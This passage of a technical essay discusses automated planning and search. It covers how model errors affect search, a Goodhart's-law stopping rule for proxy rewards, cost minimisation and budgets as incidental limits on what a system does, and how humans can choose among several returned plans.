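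To separate the effect of the model from that of the task, Jia and colleagues kept the PushT tasks and made one model less precise. Averaging solved 53 of 96 tasks at both full precision and the lowest precision, while a search that started from demonstrations fell from 86 to none. Avoiding search therefore helps only when the model is bad enough.

Deeper search does not necessarily correct such errors. *Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning* (2013) points out that a search which treats its estimates as exact becomes more likely to be misled as it goes deeper, even if the relative error of each estimate stays within a fixed limit. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyses searches that use a learned program to score each step of a mathematical solution. Generating more candidates may not help these searches, because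 they can't recover from a bad choice at any step.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when an agent that learns from a proxy reward should stop training. It treats each reward function as a direction in a space of possible behaviours and uses the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward to measure how much they differ. As training continues, each change in behaviour usually brings a smaller gain in the proxy. The agent should stop when the gain per unit of change falls below sin θ times the size of the proxy reward, because beyond that point the true reward could already be falling.

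In their experiments on small simulated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule also requires an upper limit on θ, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low.

LAMA's deadline isn't tied to errors in the model in this way. On a faster computer, LAMA would search further before the deadline, whereas an agent that follows the rule from Karwowski and colleagues would reach the same stopping point sooner.

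### When low cost is itself a restraint

Minimizing cost can also limit what a system does. A minimum-cost plan contains no unnecessary actions except zero-cost ones, while the first plan a satisficing planner finds often contains many unnecessary actions.

Suppose every action has an independent 1 per cent chance of an accident that the model leaves out. In the Gripper task with 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 actions and a 38 per cent chance of at least one accident. A robot that carries the balls one at a time needs 63 actions, which raises the chance to 47 per cent. The optimal planner is safer here, although nobody designed it for safety.

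The argument depends on harm growing with the number of actions. It fails if a harmful shortcut makes a plan shorter, as when a robot's shortest path leads through a vase. The general in Hansson and Mayer's example also cares about danger to civilians, which plan length does not measure.

Minimizing cost can remove precautions too. In the parcel task, driving the van back to the depot after the delivery would leave it where other people may expect it. The goal does not require the return trip, so an optimal planner leaves it out, and action elimination would delete it from a finished plan, even if someone else needs the van at the depot.

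### Budgets, required resources and human choice

Of the planners' own methods, a fixed budget comes closest to limiting what a system does. If the budget is 8 units of fuel and the model's fuel figures are correct, no planner, however capable, can return a plan that uses 9. The factor w sets no absolute limit. A fuel tank that holds only 8 units is a stronger limit than the budget because it restricts the van even if the model underestimates consumption.

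However, a budget limits the total cost of a plan's actions, and a better planner can achieve more within the same budget. It may find a plan within a tight budget where a weaker planner runs out of time. If harm does not count toward the budget, the better planner can also do more harm. A budget also places no limit on zero-cost actions.

Even when a planner accepts any valid plan, the plan must include whatever the goal requires. If the parcel is behind a locked door and the van's driver needs a key, every plan must include getting the key, whether the planner uses greedy search or A\*. The same holds if the goal requires money or access to a computer, and a budget that kept the planner from acquiring these things would make the task unsolvable. If the goal doesn't require them, an optimal planner will usually leave them out because acquiring them adds to the plan's cost, whereas a satisficing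 planner may acquire them needlessly.

When a planner returns several plans, a person can use knowledge that the model lacks to choose among them. On the four-state graph, a top-quality planner with a cost limit of 9 returns both routes, and a person who knows about the damage can choose the harmless one. With a limit of 7.2, it returns only the route through A. If the damage is on that route, the person can reject the plan but has no alternative.
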